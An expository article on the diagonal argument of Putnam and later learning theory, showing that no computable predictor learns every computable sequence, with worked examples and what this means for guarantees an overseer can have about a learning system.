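# Diagonal limits on universal learners and what overseers of AI can be guaranteed

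## What a universal learner would have to do

A universal learner is a method of prediction that would eventually succeed in every environment of a very wide class, usually all those that a computer program could generate. Computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot do, implies that no program can be a universal learner, because every candidate fails in some environment built from its own workings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963 against a project of the logician Rudolf Carnap, and later work in learning theory extended it to other tasks and other standards of success. The result matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a learning system, because it limits what can be promised about it in advance.

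### The prediction game

Most of the theory concerns one simple game. An infinite sequence of bits comes to light one bit at a time, and before each bit the player states a guess about it. A predictor is a rule that takes the bits seen so far and returns a guess for the next one. Suppose the sequence begins

0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1

and goes on in the same way. One predictor guesses 1 every time. It errs in rounds one, four and seven, and it will go on erring in a third of all rounds. Another guesses 1 for three rounds and after that copies the bit from three rounds back. It errs in the first round and never again.

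A predictor may also hedge by giving probabilities. One that always gives 1 a probability of two thirds captures how often each bit occurs but not the order. The usual score for such forecasts is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. The hedging predictor's loss is about 0.58 bits for each 1 and 1.58 for each 0, for a total of 8.3 bits over the nine rounds above. A predictor that says one half every time scores nine bits, and one that is certain of the right bit in every round scores zero.

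Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls the game's set-up very general, and it covers other learning problems to the extent that they translate into bit sequences. But it leaves out action, since the player only observes the bits and its guesses don't affect later ones.

### Programs and their limits

A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine can carry out step by step. In the theory, the machine has unlimited time and memory, so none of the limits below come from hardware.

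A sequence is computable if some program writes out its bits without end. The repeating sequence 011011… and the binary digits of pi are both computable. A computable predictor is a program that accepts any finite string of bits and always finishes with an answer. Some programs run forever instead, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the run will end. This is the halting problem. It follows that some sequences are not computable. If we number all programs and let the nth bit be 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it does not, no program can write out the resulting sequence. A related obstacle matters more for learning. Leshem (2026) points out in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* that no program can list all the computable predictors and nothing else.

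Environments may also involve chance. A probability measure over sequences assigns a probability to every finite string. The empty string has probability 1, and each string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit extensions. For a fair coin, each string of length t has probability 2^−t. The measure is computable if a program can calculate these probabilities to any desired precision. A computable sequence is the special case in which a computable measure gives one sequence probability 1.

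Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A million-bit string that repeats 011 has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the record. No program computes K for every object. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, notes that changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, since a fixed-length program can simulate one machine on another.

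### What counts as success

For predictors that make outright guesses, the strict standard is that every guess is right from some round on. Legg then says that the predictor can learn to predict the sequence. The definition requires only that such a round exist, not that anyone ever know which round it is or whether it has passed.

A looser standard lets errors continue forever, provided that their share of all guesses shrinks to zero. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) shows how much difference this makes, using a predictor that always guesses 1. By the strict standard, it learns only the sequences that end in an unbroken run of 1s, and there are countably many of them (one could number them first, second, third and so on). By the looser standard, it also succeeds on every sequence that has 1s everywhere except at positions 10, 100, 1000 and so on, where the bits can be anything.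 There are uncountably many of these sequences, including some that no program can produce. But the predictor has learned nothing about the bits at those positions, so its vanishing error rate is of little use if those are the important ones.

For predictors that give probabilities, the natural requirement is convergence, which means that with probability 1 the learner's probabilities for the next bit approach the true ones. On a computable sequence, the true probability of the bit that comes next is 1, so the learner's probability for it must approach 1. Eventually that probability stays above one half, and from then on guessing the likelier bit produces no errors. Convergence is therefore at least as strong as the strict standard on computable sequences, and it still makes sense in random environments, where nobody can guess every toss of a fair coin.

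Regret is the learner's total loss minus a rival's, so its definition doesn't require a true probability. Once the copying predictor is certain and right in every round, the hedger's regret against it grows by about 0.92 bits a round without limit. The strong form of the demand is that regret against each rival stay below some constant forever, whatever the sequence. If the rivals include all computable predictors and the sequence is computable, one rival contains a program for the whole sequence and loses nothing. The learner's total loss must therefore stay finite, so its loss per round must approach zero and its probabilities for the true bits must approach 1. Under log loss, constant regret against all computable rivals therefore implies convergence on every computable sequence.

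The weak form lets regret grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round goes to zero. The learner can still make infinitely many errors. Leshem uses this form with a loss that counts expected errors, and constructs a program that achieves it on every sequence against all primitive-recursive predictors, which are roughly the programs in which the length of every loop is fixed before the loop starts. No program can achieve even this against all computable predictors. A learner with no regret may also do badly if all its rivals do.

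### Predicting a sequence and naming its rule

A learner's task could instead be to state the rule behind the data. After each bit it names a program, and it succeeds if it eventually settles for good on one that produces the sequence. This is usually called identification in the limit. *Some classical results in inductive inference of recursive functions* calls a class of functions "learnable in the limit" if a single learner succeeds on every function in the class.

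For computable learners, naming the rule is easier than guessing the next bit, although it sounds harder. If a computable predictor guesses every bit correctly after some round, it can generate the rest of the sequence by treating its own guesses as data. A program for the sequence can therefore store the data up to the last error and then output the predictor's guesses. A learner that always names the program built from the most recent error stops changing its answer once the errors stop.

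The converse fails, and Belot gives an example due to Lenore and Manuel Blum. Given a numbered list of programs, a sequence is self-describing if it opens with k ones and a zero, and program number k produces the whole sequence. A learner can name the rule by counting the opening ones. Running program k to predict the next bit doesn't always work, because a computable predictor has to answer on all data. Other sequences also open with k ones and a zero, and for some k the program runs forever without an answer. Belot shows that no computable predictor learns every self-describing sequence, even by the standard that tolerates rare errors.

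### Why computable patterns

To ask for a machine that learns every pattern, we must first define "every pattern". If it means all infinite sequences, no machine can succeed. After any finite string, only one continuation matches all of a predictor's guesses, so by the strict standard it can learn at most one sequence per finite string. There are countably many finite strings but uncountably many sequences, so every predictor fails on almost all sequences, most of which contain nothing to learn.

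Narrow classes have the opposite fault of leaving out patterns that a person would spot. Leshem mentions the sequence formed by writing out all binary words one after another: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. A few lines of code can produce this sequence, but it is as complex as a sequence can be by the measure suited to machines with a fixed number of internal states.

The computable sequences include every pattern that someone could state as a procedure, and there are only countably many of them, so the counting obstacle does not apply. Suppose they are all put in a list, and in each round a learner predicts with the first sequence on the list that fits the data so far. Every wrong sequence ahead of the true one is eventually ruled out, so this rule learns every computable sequence. A universal predictor therefore exists as a mathematical function. This does not yet show that a program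 can compute it, and the most likely difficulty is producing the list.

Sterkenburg distinguishes two defences of the choice of class. The first is that nature only ever produces computable data, which he considers hard to evaluate. The second is that any prediction method people could actually follow is a program, according to the Church–Turing thesis, which is the standard view. A learner with small regret against all computable predictors would then do well whenever any usable method does. The second defence is better because it assumes nothing about nature, but by the same reasoning, the universal learner must also be a program.

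### Carnap, Putnam and the learning machine

Carnap devoted most of his effort from 1942 until his death in 1970 to inductive logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. Deductive logic determines when premises guarantee a conclusion. Carnap also wanted to measure how strongly a hypothesis is supported by evidence that neither proves nor refutes it, and he wanted the rules of a language to determine this "degree of confirmation". His 1950 book proposed a specific function, c\*. With four balls, each red or not red, there are five possible totals of red balls, from zero to four. c\* gives each total a probability of one fifth, divided equally among the arrangements with that total. If the first three balls are red, the probability that the fourth is red is then four fifths.

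Carnap's function c\* treats all individuals alike, so its predictions depend on the counts and not on the order. On the sequence 011011…, its probability for a 1 would converge to two thirds, like that of the hedging predictor. Carnap did not present c\* as definitive. He intended the symmetry for languages whose names carry no order, and he wrote in the preface that no inductive method is inferior to another in every conceivable world.

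*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) reconstructs Putnam's argument that if there were one correct degree of confirmation, a machine that predicted by it would be the "cleverest possible learning machine". Such a machine should eventually detect any computable pattern, because human inquirers could. It should also be computable, or it would not be a machine. Putnam proved that no degree of confirmation meets both conditions. He did this by constructing a data sequence that goes against the machine's predictions at each step.

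Putnam's example of a pattern was a row of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that "no physicist would seriously consider a law like Putnam's prime number law", and that he had in mind only laws of finite span, where the next item depends on a fixed number of items just before it, as in the sequence 011011… but not in the prime-number pattern. His reply is reasonable as a remark about physics, but it fails as a defence of a universal learning machine, because he accepts that the machine will miss patterns a short program can generate.

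Putnam's argument that scientists escape the proof also had a gap. He believed they do so by relying on hypotheses that people actually propose and keeping to the first one that fits the data. Sterkenburg, following earlier work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that any program supplying the hypotheses will omit some computable pattern. If the hypotheses come from elsewhere, the method as a whole is no longer a program, and Carnap's functions could use the same outside help. Ray Solomonoff, working independently of Putnam, proposed an "optimum" learner in 1964 that detects every computable pattern but is not itself computable.

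Putnam also wanted inductive logic to cover a language rich enough for all of empirical science. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find that this demand by itself conflicts with computability. In a well-known framework from 1982, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. A formula of arithmetic that defined such probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The most natural weakening they consider replaces truth with provability, which makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

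### The overseer's question

An overseer is the person, institution or system that must decide, from a finite record, whether to rely on a learner. Suppose the copying predictor has made no error for a million rounds. That record could be the start of the sequence that repeats 011 forever or of one that changes to all zeros on the next round, and short programs produce both.

Two of the standards of success, being right from some round on and converging with probability 1, set no deadline for the learner. A bound on regret can hold at every round, but it only compares the learner with competitors that may also be failing. The overseer of an AI system can test it, examine what it has learned from examples, or try to prove something about its program. What can these methods guarantee about the learner on data nobody has seen?

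## How to build a sequence that defeats a given predictor

No guarantee about unseen data can cover every computable environment, because anyone who has a computable predictor's program can use it to produce a sequence on which the predictor fails. In each round, they run the predictor on the bits so far and append a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. There is always such a bit because the two probabilities add up to 1. If both are exactly one half, a fixed rule such as "choose 1" breaks the tie. Repeating these steps produces a diagonal sequence for that predictor.

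The procedure uses only the predictor's program, which by assumption always finishes with an answer. The procedure is therefore a program that writes out bits without end, so the diagonal sequence is computable. The sequence is also the same on every run, so someone with a copy of the predictor could compute the first million bits in advance and store them.

The predictor cannot converge on this sequence, because the probability it assigns to the actual next bit never exceeds one half and so cannot approach 1. Its log loss is at least one bit per round. A rival that contains a program for the sequence has zero loss, so the predictor's regret against this rival grows by at least one bit per round. A predictor that ignored the data and always assigned probability one half to each bit would do at least as well as the original predictor.

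A learner cannot escape this construction by adapting to the data. It may revise its whole method after every error, but if the revisions depend only on the data, they are part of the program that the construction runs. If the learner has found a pattern in the first thousand bits and now favours a 1, the construction makes the next bit 0.

Sterkenburg states Putnam's result as a conflict between two conditions on a predictor:

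- (I) The predictor is reliable, or optimal, for computability.
- (II) The predictor is computable.

A predictor is "reliable" if it converges in every computable environment, and "optimal" if its log-loss regret against each computable predictor stays below some constant. The theorem is that no computable predictor satisfies (I) under either reading. For any computable predictor, one diagonal sequence proves both cases, since on that sequence the predictor neither converges nor keeps its regret bounded.

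### A worked example with Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (ones + 1)/(rounds + 2), counting only the rounds already played. Carnap's function c\* gives the same values as this rule when balls are classed only as red or not red. If ties go to 1, the construction runs as follows.

| Round | Probability of a 1 | Bit output | Probability of that bit | Log loss (bits) | Total loss (bits) |
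|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1.58 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 1.32 | 4.91 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 5.91 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 1.22 | 7.13 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 8.13 |
| 8 | 5/9 | 0 | 4/9 | 1.17 | 9.30 |

After an even number of rounds the counts are tied, so the next digit is 1. After an odd number there is one more 1 than there are 0s, so the rule favours 1 and the next digit is 0. The sequence is therefore 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. After 1,000 rounds the total loss is about 1,004.7 bits, slightly worse than the 1,000 bits lost by a predictor that always assigns each digit probability one half.

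The simple rule "guess the opposite of the last bit" makes at most one error on this sequence, in the first round. Laplace's rule fails because, like c\*, it uses only the counts.

### Outright guesses

If the predictor makes outright guesses, the construction outputs the opposite of each one. The copying predictor opens with three guesses of 1, so its diagonal sequence opens with three 0s. In the next three rounds the predictor copies those 0s, so the sequence continues with three 1s, and so on:

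0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 …

The predictor is wrong in every single round, although the sequence repeats every six bits.

Legg proves the general version as a lemma. For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which the predictor is wrong at every step, and the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the predictor's plus a constant. One program for the sequence wraps the shortest program for the predictor in a loop that runs it, flips its guess, outputs the result and adds it to the data. The text of the loop is the same for all predictors, and its length is the constant. If a predictor's shortest program has a million bits, the sequence therefore has a program only slightly longer than that, and possibly a far shorter one.

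### Probabilities known only approximately

Laplace's rule produces exact fractions, but other computable predictors may produce only approximations, to any desired precision, which complicates the construction. If the true value is exactly one half, every approximation leaves open whether it is slightly above or slightly below, so a program that keeps refining the approximation until one side is ruled out will never halt.

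Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, avoids the comparison by having the program approximate the probability of a 1 to within 1/8. If the approximation is at most 1/2, the program outputs 1, whose true probability is at most 5/8. Otherwise it outputs 0, whose true probability is less than 5/8 because the true probability of a 1 is more than 3/8. Either way, the predictor loses at least log2(8/5), or about 0.68 bits, per step.

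Finer approximations bring the loss per round back towards one bit. If the program approximates to within 2^−(t+2) in round t, the predictor's total loss after t rounds is more than t − 1 bits. Even with the coarse approximation, the predictor gives the wrong bit a probability of at least 3/8 in every round, while a rival that has the sequence built in never errs. The average regret, measured in expected errors, therefore never falls below 3/8, so it cannot vanish. This is why Leshem's guarantee cannot extend to all computable predictors.

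Suwandi's proposition concerns average performance, so it is harder to dismiss as a point about one odd sequence. Suppose the data come from a mixture (a weighted average of many hypotheses' probabilities) that gives every computable sequence positive weight. Let w be the weight of the predictor's diagonal sequence. Over H rounds, the predictor's expected log loss exceeds the mixture's own by at least 0.68wH − 1 bits, because the mixture gives the first H bits of the diagonal sequence a probability of at least w, however large H is, while the predictor gives them at most (5/8)^H. For w = 1/1000, the bound is about 5.8 bits after 10,000 rounds, and it keeps growing with H.

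How much this matters in practice depends on the weight w. For a large predictor, w could be as small as 2^−1000, and then the bound is below zero for longer than anyone will ever run the predictor. Suwandi also notes that the result does not rule out guarantees over a fixed number of rounds, predictors chosen to suit the number of rounds, or guarantees for narrower classes of environments.

### Predictors that may never answer

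The construction needs a prediction in every round, so it works only against a predictor that always gives one. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes a machine, devised by the mathematician Karlis Podnieks, that sometimes doesn't. Given n bits of data, the machine runs all programs numbered up to log2(n) in parallel. As soon as one of them outputs those n bits followed by another bit, the machine predicts that bit. If no program does this, the machine runs forever.

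Suppose program N produces the data. Once there are 2^N bits, the machine always answers, because program N is among those it runs. A program that has led to a wrong prediction no longer fits the data, so each program can cause at most one error. The machine therefore makes at most about 20 errors in the first million rounds, and its error rate goes to zero on every computable sequence.

No predictor that always answers can achieve this, since it errs in every round on its own diagonal sequence. When we apply the same construction to Podnieks's machine, the construction must at some point wait for an answer that never comes. Otherwise it would produce a computable sequence on which the machine is always wrong, and no such sequence exists. The machine avoids this defeat by sometimes not answering, but while it is still running, its user can't tell whether an answer will come.

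A machine that may leave some questions unanswered still cannot learn every computable sequence by the strict standard, which requires errors to stop eventually. Suppose one could. Any finite string followed by 0s forever is computable, so after any string there must be some continuation on which the machine answers. A program can try all continuations in parallel until it finds one, add it to the data, and then add the opposite of the machine's answer. Repeating this produces a computable sequence on which the machine makes infinitely many errors. The stretches between errors may be very long, so this does not conflict with an error rate that goes to zero.

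Putnam's own construction has the same structure. As Sterkenburg reconstructs it, the program adds 0s until the predictor gives a further 0 a probability above one half, then adds a 1 and starts again. If the predictor could detect every computable pattern, the probability would always pass one half eventually, because endless 0s are such a pattern. Applied to Laplace's rule, this gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The program only has to find a point at which the probability has passed one half, not calculate it in every round, so Putnam's proof also covers some predictors that aren't computable.

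### Better learners but no best one

This kind of defeat is easy to fix. The copying predictor that looks three rounds back learns exactly those sequences that eventually repeat every three bits. One that looks six rounds back learns all of these and also 000111000111…, which defeated the first predictor. The diagonal sequence for this second predictor is six 0s, six 1s, six 0s and so on, which a predictor that looks twelve rounds back can learn. We can keep doubling the distance, and each new predictor will learn everything the previous one could and more, but each will also have a diagonal sequence that defeats it.

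When predictions are probabilities, a mixture can make the repair. This one gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to a predictor that is certain of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Sterkenburg proves that a mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any component by at most minus the base-2 logarithm of the component's starting weight, which is one bit here. The mixture is therefore at most one bit worse than Laplace's rule on any data. On the alternating sequence, its total loss never exceeds one bit, compared with 9.3 bits for Laplace's rule after eight rounds.

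But consider the new learner's diagonal sequence. In round one, it gives a 1 the average of one half and 1, which is three quarters, so the first bit is 0. This contradicts the added sequence, whose weight drops to zero, and Laplace's rule is all that remains. The result is

0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 …

which alternates from the third round on. The repair covered one particular sequence and not the idea of alternation. If we repair the learner again in the same way, with half the weight on this new sequence, the next diagonal sequence is 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 …, which alternates from the fourth round on.

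Adding many sequences at once is more efficient. Belot shows how to add any list of sequences that a single program can produce, such as all those that eventually alternate or all those that eventually repeat. The new learner counts its own errors. While the count is even, it guesses as the old learner would. While the count is odd, it follows the first sequence on the list that fits the data, searching only as many entries as there are bits so far, and falls back on the old learner if none fits. If the old learner can learn the data, it makes no errors from some round on. If the count is ever even after that round, it stays even and the new learner makes no further errors. Otherwise the count stays odd, which also means the errors have stopped. The same reasoning covers every sequence on the list.

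Leshem combines an entire class of predictors in a related way. His program adds primitive-recursive predictor number e at round e(e+1)/2, with starting weight 1/((e+1)(e+2)). Only finitely many predictors are active at any round, and the starting weights sum to 1. The combined predictor cannot itself be primitive recursive. If it were, its diagonal sequence would be primitive recursive too, and one of the predictors it has to compete with would predict that sequence perfectly. Leshem also constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive-recursive predictor has a long-run error rate of one half, no better than chance, while a combined predictor with its members in a suitable order has an error rate that goes to zero. The combined predictor is still a program, so it also has a diagonal sequence.

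No learner can finish this process. In Putnam's words, which Belot quotes, "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine". A 1972 theorem of Jānis Bārzdiņš, which Belot presents, implies that a single program can list everything that an always-answering predictor learns. For each finite string, the list contains the sequence that begins with the string and then follows the predictor's guesses. No such list contains all computable sequences. If the listed sequences are the rows of a table, flipping the bits on the diagonal (the first bit of the first sequence, the second bit of the second, and so on) gives a computable sequence that differs from every row. This is why the proof is called a diagonal argument. It also shows that no program can produce the list of all computable sequences that the earlier learner was supposed to work through.

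### The order of choice

Putnam's theorem gives every computable predictor a computable sequence that defeats it. No computable sequence defeats every predictor, because Legg shows that for any computable sequence, some predictor is right from the first bit. This predictor counts the bits so far, runs the program for the sequence one bit further and returns that bit. It is at most slightly more complex than the sequence, and the diagonal sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor it defeats. Every predictor therefore has a rival of about the same complexity or less that correctly predicts every bit of the sequence that defeats it.

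Reversing every guess is an even quicker way to get such a rival. Belot calls the result an "evil twin". The twin of the copying predictor guesses the opposite of the bit from three rounds back. If it also reverses the three opening guesses, it predicts 000111… without error. But on 011011… it is wrong in every round from the fourth on. A predictor and its twin can never both learn the same sequence, so a rival's success on the sequence that defeats a predictor is poor evidence that the rival is a better learner.

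The order in which the learner and the environment are chosen therefore matters. If a class of environments is fixed first, and a single program can list the sequences in it, then some computable learner succeeds on all of them. If the learner is fixed first and the environment can be any computable sequence, success can't be guaranteed. An overseer who wants a guarantee for a particular learner has to specify which environments the guarantee should cover.

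The theorem does not establish how likely the learner is to encounter its diagonal sequence, or how common its other failures are. A predictor can fail even when nobody uses its predictions to generate the data. Many ordinary processes alternate between two states, for example, and Laplace's rule would fail on all of them. For a complicated predictor, the diagonal sequence may have no description much shorter than the predictor itself, in which case data seem unlikely to follow it by accident.

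## How simple and how common the defeating sequences are

Every computable predictor has a sequence that defeats it. How much this matters depends partly on how simple and how common such sequences are. If they were all extremely complicated or slow to compute, an overseer could perhaps ignore them.

### Why a powerful predictor must be complex

A more modest goal is to learn only the simple sequences, say all those with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most n bits. Legg proves that for each n some computable predictor can do this, but that its own complexity must be about n bits.

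Take any predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Its diagonal sequence can't be one of them, so that sequence must have complexity greater than n. But the diagonal sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the loop that flips the guesses takes c bits, then

n < K(diagonal sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c

and the predictor's complexity is more than n − c. With a loop of 200 bits, for example, a predictor whose shortest program has 10,000 bits must fail on some sequence of complexity 10,200 or less.

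Legg also constructs a predictor that comes close to this bound. The predictor stores h, the number of programs up to n bits long that output bits forever. After seeing k bits of data, it runs all the programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have each produced k + 1 bits, then predicts the next bit with one that fits the data. Once k is large enough, only the h endless programs get that far, and the data eventually rule out the wrong ones. Since h is less than 2^(n+1), storing it takes about n bits, and the rest of the predictor is short. No program can compute h from n, because a predictor that used it would be simpler than the lower bound allows.

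A complex sequence can be easy to learn. A million random bits followed by 0s forever have a complexity of about a million, yet the predictor that always guesses 0 learns the sequence. Legg therefore uses a second measure, the length of the shortest predictor that can learn the sequence. He proves that for every n there is a sequence of complexity about n that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn.

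The proof combines all the always-answering predictors shorter than n bits into one, which in each round follows the member with the fewest errors so far. On the combined predictor's diagonal sequence, the member it follows is wrong every time. If any member ever stopped making errors, the combined predictor would eventually follow a member that had stopped, and would then stop making errors too. But the combined predictor is wrong in every round, so every member must err infinitely often. For example, if the only members are "always 0" and "always 1", and ties go to "always 0", the diagonal sequence is 1 0 1 0 …, which defeats both.

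To identify which short programs always answer, the combined predictor needs the number of such programs, which again takes about n bits. Legg concludes that a predictor for such a sequence must contain information that nobody could learn from any amount of the sequence.

### How costly the hard sequences are

These sequences are also very slow to compute. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, writes the nth bit within 2^n steps. After n bits of data, the predictor runs every program up to n bits long for 2^(n+1) steps. It keeps those that have reproduced the data and written at least one more bit, and it predicts with the first of them in a fixed order. Once n is large enough, it always keeps a correct program, and any wrong program earlier in the order eventually contradicts the data or fails to finish in time.

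A sequence that only complex predictors can learn must therefore exceed the 2^n limit at infinitely many positions, whichever program generates it. A machine that performs a billion billion steps per second would take about 40,000 years to perform 2^100 steps. The same proof works if 2^n is replaced by a faster-growing computable function such as 2^(2^n), so the hard sequences exceed that limit too.

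This is reassuring about the sequences but not about the predictors that people use. Legg's short predictor is extremely slow. With 100 bits of data it runs about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, which is more than 10^60 steps. A predictor fast enough to be useful has a diagonal sequence that is almost as fast to generate, because each bit takes one run of the predictor and one flip. Laplace's rule, for example, fails on a sequence simple enough for a child to continue. Legg argues more generally that powerful predictors must still be complex under any measure that also counts time or memory, provided that flipping a bit adds little complexity. Learning in the limit becomes trivial if only the environment's computing time is limited. Limiting the predictor's time as well makes the problem realistic again, but much harder to analyse.

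### Learners just outside their class

Legg's slow predictor couldn't be much faster, because its own diagonal sequence would then fall within the 2^n limit, and it would have to learn a sequence that contradicts its every guess. The same argument applies to any class of predictors for which running a member and flipping its guesses gives a sequence that some other member predicts perfectly. A learner that succeeds wherever some member of such a class does must be outside the class.

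A defeating sequence need not be far outside the set a learner can learn. Belot reports a theorem of Bārzdiņš that covers the strict standard, under which errors must eventually stop. A computable predictor can learn every sequence in a set if and only if some computable time limit is enough to compute all but finitely many bits of each sequence. Every learner therefore has a time limit beyond which it is not reliable, and for every limit there is a learner that is reliable within it but itself needs somewhat more time than the limit allows.

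The current example is the program that Leshem published in July 2026, which competes with every primitive-recursive predictor and so cannot be primitive recursive itself. Once predictor number e has joined the combination, the program's regret against it after N rounds is at most

e(e+1)/2 + √N × (ln((e+1)(e+2)) + 0.43)

expected errors. Against predictor number 10, this comes to about 5,400 errors in a million rounds, or roughly half a percent. Against predictor number 1,000 it comes to about 515,000, which is almost no guarantee. Most of that is the first term, the price of waiting for the predictor to join. If the numbering follows program length, a typical 40-bit program has a number of around 10^12 and joins after more than 10^23 rounds. The bound holds for any computable numbering, so a user can put the most promising predictors first, but then the user has to know which ones are promising.

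Leshem notes that a trained language model with fixed weights, finite precision and suitably bounded running time is a primitive-recursive predictor. His program therefore competes with every such model in the long run, though he claims nothing about its efficiency.

For many random sources, leaving out the more powerful predictors doesn't raise the program's long-run error rate. Suppose the source's statistics don't change over time, one long run is enough to reveal them, and its probabilities are computable. Leshem proves that with probability 1 the program's long-run error rate is then the lowest that any computable predictor can achieve. This is because Prediction by Partial Matching, a method from text compression, already achieves this rate, and Leshem shows that it is primitive recursive, so it is one of the rivals. He extends the result to sources with hidden states whose probabilities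 change over time by a primitive-recursive rule. The sequences that defeat the program are therefore not typical outputs of any of these sources.

Gaps of this kind also exist inside the primitive-recursive class, which logicians divide into levels by how fast the functions grow. Building on a theorem by Robert Di Paola, Leshem shows that for each level from the third up, there is a sequence on which every predictor of that level has a long-run error rate of one half, while a predictor from the next level makes no errors.

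### Comparing successes with failures

By the strict standard, each predictor succeeds on countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. Belot shows that by the looser standard, which only requires the error rate to go to zero, every predictor has uncountably many successes and uncountably many failures. Countability no longer distinguishes the two sets, so he compares them using a notion of size from topology. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite string can be extended to one that no sequence in the set begins with. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and co-meagre if its complement is meagre.

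A game gives a more intuitive definition of a meagre set. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding a finite string of any length. Player I wins if the finished sequence belongs to a chosen set, and Player II wins if it doesn't. The set is meagre exactly when Player II has a strategy that wins whatever Player I does.

Let the chosen set be the sequences on which a given predictor's error rate goes to zero. Player II can win by doubling the length of the sequence at every turn, using only bits the predictor gets wrong. Suppose the predictor always guesses 1 and Player I opens with a million 1s. Player II answers with a million 0s. If Player I then adds a trillion 1s, Player II adds slightly more than a trillion 0s. After each of Player II's turns, the predictor has been wrong on at least half the bits, so its error rate can't go to zero. The set of sequences on which the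 predictor succeeds is therefore meagre, which makes the set on which it fails co-meagre.

If the predictor and the sequences must all be computable, the predictor's successes and failures are both countable sets. Every finite string begins some sequences of each kind, and ordinary topology can't distinguish the two sets either. But we can also require Player II's strategy to be computable, and a set that Player II can beat this way is called effectively meagre. The doubling strategy is computable because it only involves running the predictor, so the computable sequences on which a computable predictor succeeds are effectively meagre.

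The self-describing sequences, which open with k ones and a zero and are produced by program number k, are not effectively meagre. Against any computable strategy, Player I can open with k ones and a zero and then play only 0s, where program number k simulates this game. A standard theorem guarantees that such a k exists. A predictor that may give no answer on some other data can learn all these sequences by running program number k. Letting a predictor sometimes run forever therefore expands the set of computable sequences it can learn in a way that tolerating rare errors does not.

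Belot obtains a similar result for predictors that give probabilities in random environments. The environments in which a predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones, even if rare exceptions are allowed, form a meagre set. In the proof, the opponent keeps changing the environment so that the bit the predictor considers less likely has a true probability of about nine tenths. This result depends on which probability measures count as close, and Belot acknowledges that his definition of closeness is one of several natural ones.

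A meagre set can still have probability 1, however. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, mentions the sequences in which the share of 1s tends to one half. A fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1, yet the set of them is meagre, because Player II can add enough 1s at every turn to push the share above nine tenths. Belot's results are therefore best understood as describing how a predictor fares against an opponent who has infinitely many turns, each as long as they like, rather than how often ordinary data will defeat it.

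### The charge of Bayesian immodesty

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability measure over sequences, and updates it as the bits arrive. The learner can also assign a probability to "yes" for a yes-or-no question about the whole sequence, such as whether it is periodic. A theorem that Paul Lévy published in 1937 implies that, with probability 1 under the prior, this probability will converge to 1 if the answer is yes and to 0 if it is no. Philosophers have often cited such theorems in favour of Bayesianism. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that they count against it.

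Consider a prior that gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to a list of all periodic sequences. The first sequence on the list gets nine tenths of that second half, the next gets nine hundredths, and so on. An opponent can make this learner switch between "periodic" and "not periodic" forever. The opponent first follows one of the periodic sequences. Each bit halves the coin's weight and leaves that sequence's weight unchanged, so the learner comes to favour "periodic". The opponent then picks each bit to contradict the likeliest periodic sequence remaining. Each of these bits removes at least nine tenths of the weight left on periodic sequences but only half of the coin's, so the learner soon favours "not periodic" and the opponent can start again.

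Belot calls a prior open-minded about a question if no finite amount of data could commit it to one side for good. For questions like this one, he proves that an open-minded prior wavers forever on a co-meagre set of sequences, even though it gives that set probability zero. Every open-minded method fails on a co-meagre set here, but Belot's complaint is specific to Bayesianism. He says it makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory", because no prior allows the learner any doubt about its eventual success. Moving some weight onto the sequences where a prior fails doesn't help, because the new prior fails on other sequences and gives them probability zero too.

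Belot considers two ways a Bayesian might reply. The first is to dismiss the failures as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that all experience is a dream. But observation eventually rules out every false sequence in this problem, whereas it can't rule out sceptical fantasies. The second is to declare open-minded priors irrational. Belot's counterexample is an astronomer who records each second which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is nearer to the planet, and wonders whether the record is periodic or chaotic. It seems wrong to require the astronomer to believe that some finite record would settle the matter whatever came later. Belot adds that a related problem affects every prior. Any Bayesian weather forecaster is certain that their forecasts will match the actual frequency of snow in the long run, both on the days when they think snow at least as likely as not and on the other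 days, but they are wrong for a co-meagre set of weather records.

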